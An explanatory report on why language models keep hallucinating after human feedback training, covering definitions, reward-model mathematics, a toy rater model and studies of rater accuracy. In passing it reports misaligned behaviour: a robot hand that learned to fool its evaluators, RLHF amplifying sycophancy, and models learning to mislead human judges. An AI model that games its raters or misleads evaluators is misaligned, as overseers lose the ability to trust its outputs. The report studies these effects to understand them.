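# Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination under human feedback training

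## The two kinds of error and how feedback training works

In research on language models, hallucination means fluent text that is false or that has no support in the material the model was supposed to use. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents. The result, called a base model, has learned which continuations are likely, but not necessarily which are true. Most developers then use feedback training, in which people write example answers for the model to imitate, then compare the answers it produces, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are trained this way and still hallucinate.

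Researchers disagree about why. One proposal attributes the weakness to the people who compare the outputs. They can check two summaries against the original article, but they usually have no source at hand for checking two answers about medieval tax law. Testing this proposal requires separating errors about a document from errors about the world, and researchers define that distinction in several conflicting ways.

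### Competing definitions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4 in 2023, distinguishes closed-domain from open-domain hallucination in a footnote. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a user instructs the model to use only the information in a given context and the model makes up information that was not there, whether or not it is true. OpenAI's example is a summary that includes information missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model confidently makes a false claim about the world without drawing on any supplied text.

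The company also measured the two kinds of hallucination differently. For closed-domain hallucinations, it used human evaluation and GPT-4 as an automatic classifier. For open-domain ones, it collected real-world data flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and built a factual reference set "where it was possible to do so". That qualification suggests that errors about the world are harder to check.

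A closed-domain error is a claim that contradicts, or isn't supported by, a document the model was told to rely on. OpenAI's wording describes extra information, but a summary that contradicts its article also contains something the article does not, so it is natural to count both. An open-domain error is a false claim about the world that the model makes without such a document.

Researchers on automatic summarization had an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary as a hallucination if the source document did not support it. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. One of their source articles reported that the politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's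 nomination for London mayor. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it mixed up details from the article. A summary that named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith" contained an extrinsic one. Summaries that dated the election to 2016 also contained an extrinsic hallucination, because the year, though correct, did not appear in the article.

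Another pair of terms is faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied document whether or not the document is true, and factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts these senses from Maynez and colleagues and notes that other researchers had treated the source document as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) then turned the pair into two types of hallucination, failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality.

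Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected to that last step in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark. They argued that "hallucination" should mean inconsistency with what the model had access to, and they treated factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so they count it as a factual error rather than a hallucination. They kept the definition of intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input, but redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data on a point that the input neither supports nor refutes.

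### One news item under four schemes

Suppose a newspaper prints this:

> The Golden Gate Bridge closed to traffic for six hours on Sunday while crews repaired a joint in the roadway. Nobody was hurt. The bridge opened in 1947.

The closure is invented, but the example treats the item's report of it as correct. The item is wrong about the opening, which took place in 1937, and has nothing about where the bridge leads. The real bridge joins San Francisco to Marin County, while the Bay Bridge goes to Oakland. The first four rows below are sentences from possible summaries. In the last row, the model has no document, and a user has asked when the bridge opened.

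| Output | Closed / open domain | Intrinsic / extrinsic, 2020 sense | Intrinsic / extrinsic, 2025 sense | Faithfulness and factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge closed for six days." | Closed-domain error | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Unfaithful, false |
| "The bridge, which leads to Oakland, closed for six hours." | Closed-domain error | Extrinsic | Fits both definitions | Unfaithful, false |
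| "The bridge, which leads to Marin County, closed for six hours." | Closed-domain error | Extrinsic, but factual | Intrinsic | Unfaithful, true |
| "The bridge, which opened in 1947, closed for six hours." | No error | No hallucination | No hallucination, but a factual error | Faithful, false |
| "It opened in 1927." (no document) | Open-domain error | Outside the scheme | Extrinsic | False; faithfulness does not apply |

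"Six days" is an error under every scheme, but the schemes classify Oakland differently. In the 2020 sense it is extrinsic. In the 2025 sense it is both intrinsic, because Bang and colleagues include claims that the input does not support, and extrinsic, because it conflicts with the training data on a point that the input leaves open. The wrong date with no document has no place in the 2020 scheme but is the standard case of extrinsic hallucination in 2025. A reader who compares "extrinsic" rates from a 2020 summarization paper with those from a 2025 benchmark is therefore comparing additions to a summary with wrong answers from memory.

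The 2025 sense is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore build their factual questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their test measures whether an answer agrees with Wikipedia, which for questions about settled facts is close to counting open-domain errors, whatever definition the test is based on.

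The sentence that repeats the item's date of 1947 counts as faithful in every scheme, so checking it only against the item won't reveal the error. Maynez and colleagues' procedure would also have missed it, because they checked whether a summary was true only if annotators had already found a hallucination in it, and they counted faithful summaries as acceptable. A summary that silently corrects the date to 1937 is true but unfaithful, and Bang and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination. In their example, a document gives Mars as the location of the 2024 Olympics, and a model answers "Paris" when a user asks where the Olympics are according to the document.

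*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer gives 1998. This answer is factual but unfaithful under the definitions that the 2022 survey adopted from Maynez and colleagues, which treat factuality and faithfulness as separate questions. The paper uses the case to argue that the distinction is inadequate because it automatically counts any factually correct output as faithful. That criticism works only against a version of the distinction that puts every output in one category or the other.

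### True details that the document lacks

The schemes differ most clearly on the Marin County summary. The detail is correct and many readers would welcome it, but by OpenAI's definition it is a closed-domain hallucination, because the model had instructions to use only the item. Maynez and colleagues also labelled such details hallucinations. They reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain them, but favoured allowing additions that are true and improve the summary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. In its test of answers that should rest on supplied passages, a correct statement still counts against the model if the passages do not support it.

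How often this happens depends heavily on the counting method. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators examine summaries of 500 BBC articles from four summarization systems. Depending on the system, 63 to 72 per cent of the summaries contained extrinsic additions and 17 to 20 per cent contained intrinsic errors. The researchers concluded that over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) used the same collection of BBC articles and reported that far more of the additions were true. The researchers labelled 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in 800 summaries from a system called BART. About 15.5 per cent were absent from the article but true, and 14.8 per cent were absent and not factual. In one example of a true addition, the summary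 included the first name of "Mr Juncker" and his title, President of the European Commission, neither of which was in the article.

Roughly nine in ten additions were false in one study and about half in the other. The studies tested different systems and also judged different units. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries and accepted one as factual only if all three annotators did, so a summary with a correct addition could still count as non-factual because of a single false word. Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately. They also counted a detail as non-factual when they could find nothing online to confirm or refute it, which, if anything, raises their figure for false additions. Neither figure is a general rate at which models add false information to documents.

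The Marin County summary bears more directly on what feedback training did. A person with only the news item can see that it mentions neither Marin County nor Oakland, but has to know the Bay Area or look it up to learn which of the two is wrong. Both research teams found this when labelling. Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged faithfulness from the article but had Wikipedia and Google Search available to judge truth, and Cao and colleagues often needed the same resources. The Oakland version may look better than a plain one to someone who likes informative summaries and has no strict instruction to stay within the text.

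Current usage is looser than any of these definitions. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define intrinsic hallucination as contradiction of a source document, but their example is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* in answer to a question with no source document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination partly as inconsistency with the training data, but one of its examples is a summary of an article on the Ebola vaccine that mentions China's testing of a COVID-19 vaccine. This testing did take place, and any recent training data would confirm it. Readers therefore can't rely on labels alone to tell which errors a study counted.

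### How feedback training works

Feedback training starts from a base model and runs in two stages, each with its own human data. OpenAI used the sequence below for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later assistants.

Feedback training begins with demonstrations. The developer collects prompts (typical user requests, such as "summarize this article" or "when did the Golden Gate Bridge open?") and pays people to write good answers to them. In the supervised stage, the model trains on these answers. It still learns by predicting the next word, as before, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, and it learns to answer like the people who wrote them.

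Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person paid by the developer, picks the best one or ranks them. Comparing answers is quicker than writing them, and a rater can recognize a good answer without being able to produce it. But there are still far too few comparisons to guide a long training run directly, so the developer uses them to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that raters would prefer.

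In the comparison stage, the developer optimizes the language model against the reward model's score. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts. Some developers instead use a method such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Either way, the target is what OpenAI describes in the system card as outputs "that are preferred by human labelers", and truth affects training only so far as it affects what the labelers prefer.

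### Where a person could catch an error

People are involved at only two of these steps, and they do different things at each.

People write the demonstrations that the model learns to imitate. A careful writer who summarizes the bridge item will get the six hours right, but may well add Marin County from general knowledge. A model that imitates such summaries learns to add similar details, whether or not it gets them right. Maynez and colleagues also examined the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce their own articles, which were used as the target summaries in training, and found that 73 per cent of these sentences contained additions from outside the article body. A developer can have a second person review the demonstrations before training begins, but during the supervised stage nobody judges what the model writes, and the training procedure measures only how closely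 it matches the demonstrations.

The comparisons are the only step in which a person reads and judges the model's own output. If one summary has "six days" and the other "six hours", a rater with the item on the screen can tell which is right in seconds. If the prompt is only the question about the opening year and the answers are 1927 and 1937, the rater needs to know the date or look it up. The detection rate for an error is the chance that a rater notices it while judging an output. Bang and colleagues assume that this rate differs between the two kinds of error. They write that contradictions of the input are generally easy to verify, but that hallucinations without an input are not, because the relevant truth could be anywhere in the training data.

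How thoroughly a rater checks a response depends partly on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a comparison of GPT-4 with its predecessor on 5,214 user prompts, in which OpenAI told labelers to judge whether each response was what the user would have wanted. This was an evaluation of finished models, not a training run, but it illustrates the kind of question a rater may get, which doesn't specify how much to look up. The report also acknowledges, in a passage about unsafe requests, that underspecified instructions to labelers can lead to undesired behaviour.

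After raters have compared answers, the reward model stands in for them, scoring answers that no rater reads. It has only the text of the prompt and the answer, plus whatever regularities it picked up from the raters' choices. An error that raters missed does not get a second human check unless the developer arranges one. OpenAI arranged something like this for GPT-4's errors about the world. It gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, and collected additional comparisons to train its reward models.

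According to the verification-failure account, hallucination survives feedback training because raters cannot check the facts and so do not penalize errors. If that is correct, feedback training should have reduced closed-domain errors more than open-domain errors, because a rater can check a summary against its document but often cannot practically check a claim about the world.

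## How an unnoticed error becomes a rewarded one

Raters' failure to notice errors can explain why hallucination persists through feedback training only if the missed errors influence which answer the rater picks, the reward model learns that influence, and the language model responds to it. The verification-failure account includes all of these steps, and any of them can fail.

### The premises and who proposed them

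The comparison stage optimizes for raters' approval, not for truth. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it listed plausible but incorrect answers among the system's limitations and said one reason was that "during RL [reinforcement learning] training, there's currently no source of truth". In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited conference talk in 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described feedback training as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

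Raters can reward truth only if they can recognize it. In another talk in 2023, Schulman said that raters may not have all the information they need to verify a statement, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty partial observability in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. A rater comparing two answers about the bridge's opening without a reference book is in a similar position. Casper and colleagues add that a lack of time, attention or care can have the same effect even when the information is available,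 so a rater may miss an error about a document that is on the screen.

A rater who cannot tell which answer is right still has to pick one, and will do so on other grounds. Schulman said that feedback training relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, along with the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful. If raters chose at random whenever they missed an error, training would neither penalize nor reward the error on those occasions. Training rewards an unnoticed error only if the invented material, or something that usually comes with it, makes the answer more attractive.

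Telling raters to value truth does not solve this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI asked its labelers to take truthfulness into account, using written instructions and their best judgement. Such an instruction can change how much an error matters to a rater only if the rater notices the error.

An unnoticed error is rewarded only if the reward model also learns the raters' habit instead of averaging it out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that if every label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, enough labels will recover that preference. Collecting more comparisons removes random slips, but if most raters favour an invented detail for the same reason, the average includes the mistake. The reward model then also applies the mistake to answers that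 nobody has rated. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then optimized the model on 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

Even accurate raters can produce a misleading reward. Casper and colleagues point out that if the base model's confident answers are also more often correct, the reward model will learn to favor confidence, and training will reinforce it. The reward model would then give high scores to confident false answers, even though the raters had chosen correct answers.

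Finally, the language model has to move towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Casper and colleagues conclude that feedback training will encourage misleading behaviour wherever it can trick people into approving. They class this as a fundamental problem, meaning that fully solving it would require a different method. They consider partial observability more tractable, since developers could address it with better procedures while keeping feedback training. On that view, some errors that raters miss today result from how developers run the comparisons, and giving raters a search engine or more time per answer might expose them.

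### From raters' choices to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, set out the standard equations for the comparison stage. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into chances of winning a comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

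> P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives the better one an 88 per cent chance.

The developer doesn't know the rewards and has to estimate them from the raters' choices. To do this, the developer trains the reward model to minimize a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

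> loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's and 2.13 if it is 2 lower, whether or not the preferred answer is true.

Suppose that in many similar comparisons one kind of answer wins a fraction p of the time. Write g for the gap between its reward and that of its rival. The average loss is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g), and its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) = p, which gives

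> g = log[p / (1 − p)]

The gap between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. An answer that wins 89 comparisons in 100 gets a reward about 2.1 higher than its rival's, and one that wins half gets no advantage. The gap depends on how consistently raters prefer one answer, not on how serious they think the other's fault is. A rater who spots an invented drug dose records a single preference, as does one who dislikes a clumsy phrase. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly complained that a ranking does not show how much better or more correct an answer is.

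In the comparison stage, the language model trains to maximize

> average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model at the start of the stage, normally the one that the supervised stage produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to answers have moved from those of π₀. A larger β makes movement more costly. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. The best possible solution is

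> π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same optimum and uses the same comparisons, so switching to it does not remove the raters' habits from the data.

The solution reweights the answers that the model could already give. If the starting model has no chance of producing the correct date, no reward will make it appear. If answers with an error and answers without one differ in reward by g, in favour of the clean ones, then

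> odds of an error after training = odds before × exp(−g/β)

When β = 1, a case that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also considers, this is an ordinary Bayesian update. The starting model provides the prior odds, and the raters' choices are the evidence.

### A toy model of the rater

The following toy model is the author's own, and its numbers are illustrative. A rater compares two answers about the Golden Gate Bridge. The clean answer gives the correct year of opening. The other gives the same year and adds an invented storm that delayed the ceremony. With probability d, the detection rate, the rater notices the invention and always prefers the clean answer. Otherwise the rater goes by general appeal, and the clean answer wins with probability q. Let q be 0.45, slightly below half, because the storm makes the answer livelier. The clean answer then wins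 with probability

> p = d + (1 − d)q

Suppose that 40 per cent of the model's answers contain an invention of this kind before the comparison stage, and that β = 1.

| Detection rate d | Clean answer wins | Reward gap g | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89% | 2.09 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 0.02 | 40% |
| 0 | 45% | −0.20 | 45% |

In the top row, the odds of an error start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 11/89 gives 0.08, which corresponds to an error rate of about 8 per cent. In the bottom row the rater never notices the storm, and training makes such inventions more common than before. Training has no effect when p is exactly one half, which happens at

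> d = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.45, this is about 0.09. A rater who notices one invention in eleven just offsets the appeal of the others.

Errors that raters notice easily should therefore fall by more than errors they rarely notice, which should stay at the same level or increase. If raters catch closed-domain errors more often than open-domain ones, closed-domain errors should fall further. But the change depends on how easily raters notice an error, and error type is only a rough guide to this. A misquoted figure from page 60 of a contract may be harder to catch than a wrong date for the Second World War. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that the effect of feedback training on hallucination "remains debated". Studies that pool the two kinds of error could well disagree, since the total might rise or fall depending on how many of the errors in the test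 are easy to notice.

Much depends on q. If q is exactly one half, errors do not become more common however often raters miss them, and any detection reduces them. If q is 0.6, perhaps because inventions tend to occur in muddled answers that raters dislike anyway, errors fall from 40 to 31 per cent even if raters notice none of them. A low detection rate is therefore not enough to establish the account.

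q could also be well below 0.45 when the model doesn't know the answer. The clean alternative is then an abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know, and a rater may find that much less appealing than a confident date. With q = 0.3, raters would have to notice 29 per cent of the errors for training to leave the error rate unchanged. If they noticed none, the error rate would rise from 40 to 61 per cent.

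The value of β changes the size of the effects but not their direction. With β = 0.1 and q back at 0.45, errors with d = 0.8 almost disappear, while errors with d = 0 rise from 40 to 83 per cent. A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model if the penalty for moving is low.

Research on automatic checkers also distinguishes a weak signal from a misleading one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones at random. These mistakes multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For a rater who scores answers one at a time, accepts every clean answer and misses errors at random, that factor is d. Learning slows but still goes in the right direction. A model can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors, however, because they depend on something in the answer.

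The toy model shows how this could happen if raters catch some kinds of error and not others. Suppose that 20 per cent of answers contain an error that raters notice with probability 0.8, another 20 per cent contain an error that they never notice, and the rest are clean. If each kind gets the reward implied by its comparisons with clean answers, training at β = 1 cuts the noticeable errors to about 3 per cent and raises the unnoticed ones to 28 per cent. The true total falls from 40 to 31 per cent, but the same raters would report a fall from 16 per cent to about 2. Casper and colleagues warn that because human approval is both the training signal and the usual evaluation signal, failures in training and evaluation will tend to coincide. To test this account properly, someone with better information than the raters would have to count the errors.

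The closest published analysis concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that under weak optimization a model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They also derived this reward gap from a bias in the raters' comparisons. To test this, they used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and found that choosing from a larger number increased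 sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

That result supports the last step of the account, in which a gap in reward changes behaviour. It gives less support to the claim that the gap comes from a failure to check. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's misconception. Only the second resembles an unnoticed error. They also show mathematically that, under strong optimization, a few false answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh many with low ones, so errors can increase even if they score worse on average. The toy model leaves this out because it gives every error the same reward.

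Real training also lacks the unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization that both the toy model and Shapira and colleagues assume. The detection rate may not stay constant either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), most evaluators made more mistakes when judging a model after feedback training than before it. The predicted percentages are therefore much less reliable than the predicted order.

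### Measuring a larger reduction

Error rates in a finished model cannot test the prediction on their own, because recalling a fact may be harder than copying it from a page, whatever raters notice. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 10 per cent of its summaries and 30 per cent of its answers from memory. Those rates fit the prediction, but if they were 12 and 60 per cent before the comparison stage, training reduced the errors in answers from memory far more.

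The best starting point is the model at the end of the supervised stage, because it is π₀ in the equations. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant would also include the effect of the demonstrations, and Schulman has argued that imitation can itself teach a model to make things up.

Different ways of comparing two reductions can give opposite answers. The InstructGPT paper reported that GPT-3 made up information in 41 per cent of its outputs on closed-domain tasks and InstructGPT in 21 per cent. The table compares this change, which covers both stages of training, with a hypothetical change in errors about the world.

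| | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain errors (reported) | 41% | 21% | 20 | 49% | 0.38 |
| Open-domain errors (invented) | 80% | 50% | 30 | 38% | 0.25 |

Closed-domain errors fell more by relative reduction, which would support the account, but open-domain errors fell more by percentage points and by odds ratio. The odds ratio is the odds of an error after training divided by the odds before, so a lower number means a larger reduction.

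Under these equations, the odds ratio is the better measure of training's effect, because it equals exp(−g/β) and so depends only on the reward gap and the penalty, not on the starting rate. In the earlier example of raters with d = 0.8, training lowers an error rate of 80 per cent to 33, 40 per cent to 8, and 5 per cent to 0.6. The falls are 47, 32 and 4 percentage points, and the relative reductions are 59, 81 and 87 per cent, but the odds ratio is 0.12 every time. Shapira and colleagues' result for the change in percentage points likewise includes the product of the starting shares of the two kinds of answer, which is small when either kind is rare. A study that reports only percentage points can therefore make training look ineffective against an error that was already rare.

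The odds ratio has a weakness too, because published error rates are averages over many prompts. An average of 40 per cent could mean that the model errs 40 per cent of the time on every question, or 80 per cent of the time on half of them and never on the rest. With d = 0.8, training lowers the average to 8 per cent in the first case but only to 17 per cent in the second. If the model is always wrong on 40 per cent of the questions because it has no other answer to give, training cannot change the rate, even if raters catch every error. Questions about obscure facts may often be like this. So if the open-domain error rate stays flat during the comparison stage, the reason could be that raters miss errors or that the model never offers them a better answer. Giving raters the correct facts, while keeping the prompts and the starting model the same, would help distinguish the two explanations.

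## How well raters catch each kind of error

The verification-failure account assumes that raters, in their normal working conditions, catch closed-domain errors more often than open-domain ones. A rater can check in seconds whether the Golden Gate Bridge closed for six hours or six days, because the news item is three sentences long. Most documents are longer, and raters may not read them even when they are on the screen. Several research teams have tested parts of the assumption, often by comparing ordinary raters with more careful judges.

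### News articles and conversations

For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Experts and crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) scored the summaries on four qualities, including consistency with the article. As examples, the paper gives average scores, out of 5, for three models' summaries of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover and for two human-written summaries from the news sites.

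| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Guard slips, accurate version | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Guard slips, "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Guard slips, "caught on camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Footballer Radamel Falcao, human-written | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Plane over the Baltic Sea, human-written | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The experts gave two summaries full marks for consistency and the other three 2.0 or less. The crowd workers gave the first two an average of 3.50 and the other three 3.47. They gave their lowest score to the "camera camera camera" summary, which is faithful but badly written, so they may have been reacting to the prose. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate typical problems, and five summaries can't establish a detection rate. But anyone could have checked these summaries against a news article, and the crowd workers'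 scores would still be almost useless for telling which ones were consistent.

Errors in news summaries may also be easier to catch than errors in dialogue summaries. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) examined summaries of dialogues and found many factual errors in those written by models of every size. It also tested language models, including GPT-4, as judges of whether the summaries were factually correct, and they performed poorly. GPT-4 can process a transcript in seconds, so lack of time doesn't explain its mistakes. Some errors are hard to recognize even with the whole document available.

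### Long documents

*LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summarizing long texts. Of these, 73 per cent included no human evaluation of the models' summaries, and those that did ran into problems such as low agreement between annotators. *LongEval* then ran its own annotation studies on two datasets, SQuALITY, which is based on short stories, and PubMed, which contains biomedical papers. Asking annotators to judge smaller units, such as single clauses, reduced the standard deviation between their faithfulness scores, in one case from 18.5 to 6.8.

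Variance is about seven times lower when annotators judge clause by clause than when they make coarse judgements. If their mistakes were independent, a developer would need roughly seven coarse judgements to match the precision of one made clause by clause. Feedback training usually collects coarse judgements, because the rater only picks the better output. Agreement is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since raters can agree because they all overlooked the same error.

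Summaries of whole books are especially hard to check. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summarization, contrasts judging a summary's coherence, which requires only the summary, with judging its faithfulness, which requires comparing it with the book. At 250 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes almost seven hours to read. A contradiction might be quick to confirm if the rater knows which chapter to open. An unsupported addition takes longer, because the rater has to search the entire book to be sure that the detail isn't there. A developer who trains a model to summarize books therefore can't rely on the quick checks that are possible with a short news item.

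### Claims without a document

Checking a claim about the world can be quick. A rater who knows that Paris is the capital of France will catch a wrong answer faster than one who has to find a clause in a contract. Checking takes longer when the rater doesn't know the fact or when an answer contains many facts.

*FActScore* (2023) is a method for measuring the second problem. A checker splits a long answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compares each with a chosen knowledge source, such as an encyclopedia. The answer's score is

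> supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

If the source supports 20 of an answer's 25 atomic facts, the answer scores 80 per cent. The method's designers describe it as rigorous but "time-consuming and costly", so they also built an automatic version. If a person needed one minute per fact, for example, comparing two 25-fact answers would take 50 minutes.

Once a checker has found the right encyclopedia page, checking a claim about the world is much like checking a summary against an article. Much of the extra work is finding the page. For LongFact, a test of long factual answers, a program called SAFE does this work, using GPT-3.5 and Google Search to evaluate the answers, according to Bang and colleagues. A human rater with a search engine could do the same, given enough time.

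### Both kinds of error in the same outputs

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check the same outputs for both kinds of error. The workers answered yes or no for each of ten error types: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding a chatbot's scope (for example, by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction.

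The study separates errors about the input from errors about the world. It defines inconsistency as misrepresenting or changing information in the request, including any article to be summarized, and factual error as a false statement, whatever the request said. These categories don't exactly match closed-domain and open-domain error. An annotator might not mark an added detail such as Marin County as inconsistent, because it changes nothing in the article, and a misquoted figure can be both inconsistent and false. The tasks were summarizing news, writing product descriptions from Amazon specifications, and answering how-to questions. Only the how-to questions lacked a source text, but the published error rates pool all three tasks.

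The first experiment used 900 outputs from four models and from the human-written reference texts. One group of workers marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers asked the error markers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay allowed little time for this. Error markers received £0.60 per pair of outputs, and the median pay across all the experiments was over £13 an hour. At £13 an hour, £0.60 covers less than three minutes to read the prompt and both outputs and check each output for a list of faults.

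Agreement between workers was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, and highest for refusals, at 0.94. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the extra effort of checking a fact compared with spotting a refusal. The workers also had trouble keeping the error types separate. As an attention check, the researchers showed them some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. The workers marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the truth of a statement does not depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall opinion of a response, which then influences how they judge each error type.

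To measure how much each error type mattered to overall preference, Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted one group's quality scores from the other group's error marks. An error type's weight is the expected fall in quality score when that error is present. Six of the ten types had some weight. Refusal had by far the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency had much lower weights. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, each in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs.

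Low weights could mean that the people scoring quality missed the errors, or that they noticed them and didn't much care. The regression can't tell which, because different people scored quality and labeled the errors. Either would weaken the penalty for an error in feedback training. The low weight for inconsistency fits poorly with the verification-failure account, which assumes that raters notice and penalize errors about the input. Refusal has a high weight, and raters may penalize abstentions in the same way.

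Workers who checked for errors before scoring quality gave scores that correlated more closely with the errors. A developer could therefore give truth more weight in the comparisons by asking raters to look for errors first.

#### The effect of an assertive tone

In a second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. They added Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, and dropped the human-written texts. To estimate the true error rate, they also marked 300 examples themselves for each error type. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the crowd workers and the researchers marked each error, excluding refusals. The "ceiling" columns show the workers' rate divided by the researchers' rate, a calculation made for this report.

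| Instruction | Inconsistency: workers | Researchers | Ceiling | Factual error: workers | Researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 58% | 7.1 | 12.5 | 57% |
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 33% | 4.3 | 20.3 | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 13% | 2.2 | 24.6 | 9% |
| Simple language | 4.1 | 16.7 | 25% | 5.1 | 25.0 | 20% |
| Complex language | 2.4 | 10.2 | 24% | 4.4 | 18.6 | 24% |

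If 15.2 per cent of outputs were inconsistent and the workers marked only 5.0 per cent, they caught at most a third of the inconsistent ones, and fewer if any of their marks were wrong. This assumes that the outputs the researchers marked were typical of the ones the workers saw.

For answers written without any instruction on style, the ceiling was 33 per cent for inconsistency and 21 per cent for factual error. This difference is in the direction the account predicts, but it almost disappears for cautious answers and is absent for complex ones. Tone made far more difference than error type. For inconsistency, the ceiling fell from 58 per cent in cautious answers to 13 per cent in assertive ones, and for factual error it fell from 57 to 9 per cent. In the earlier toy model, a detection rate of 9 per cent only just cancels a slight preference for invented details.

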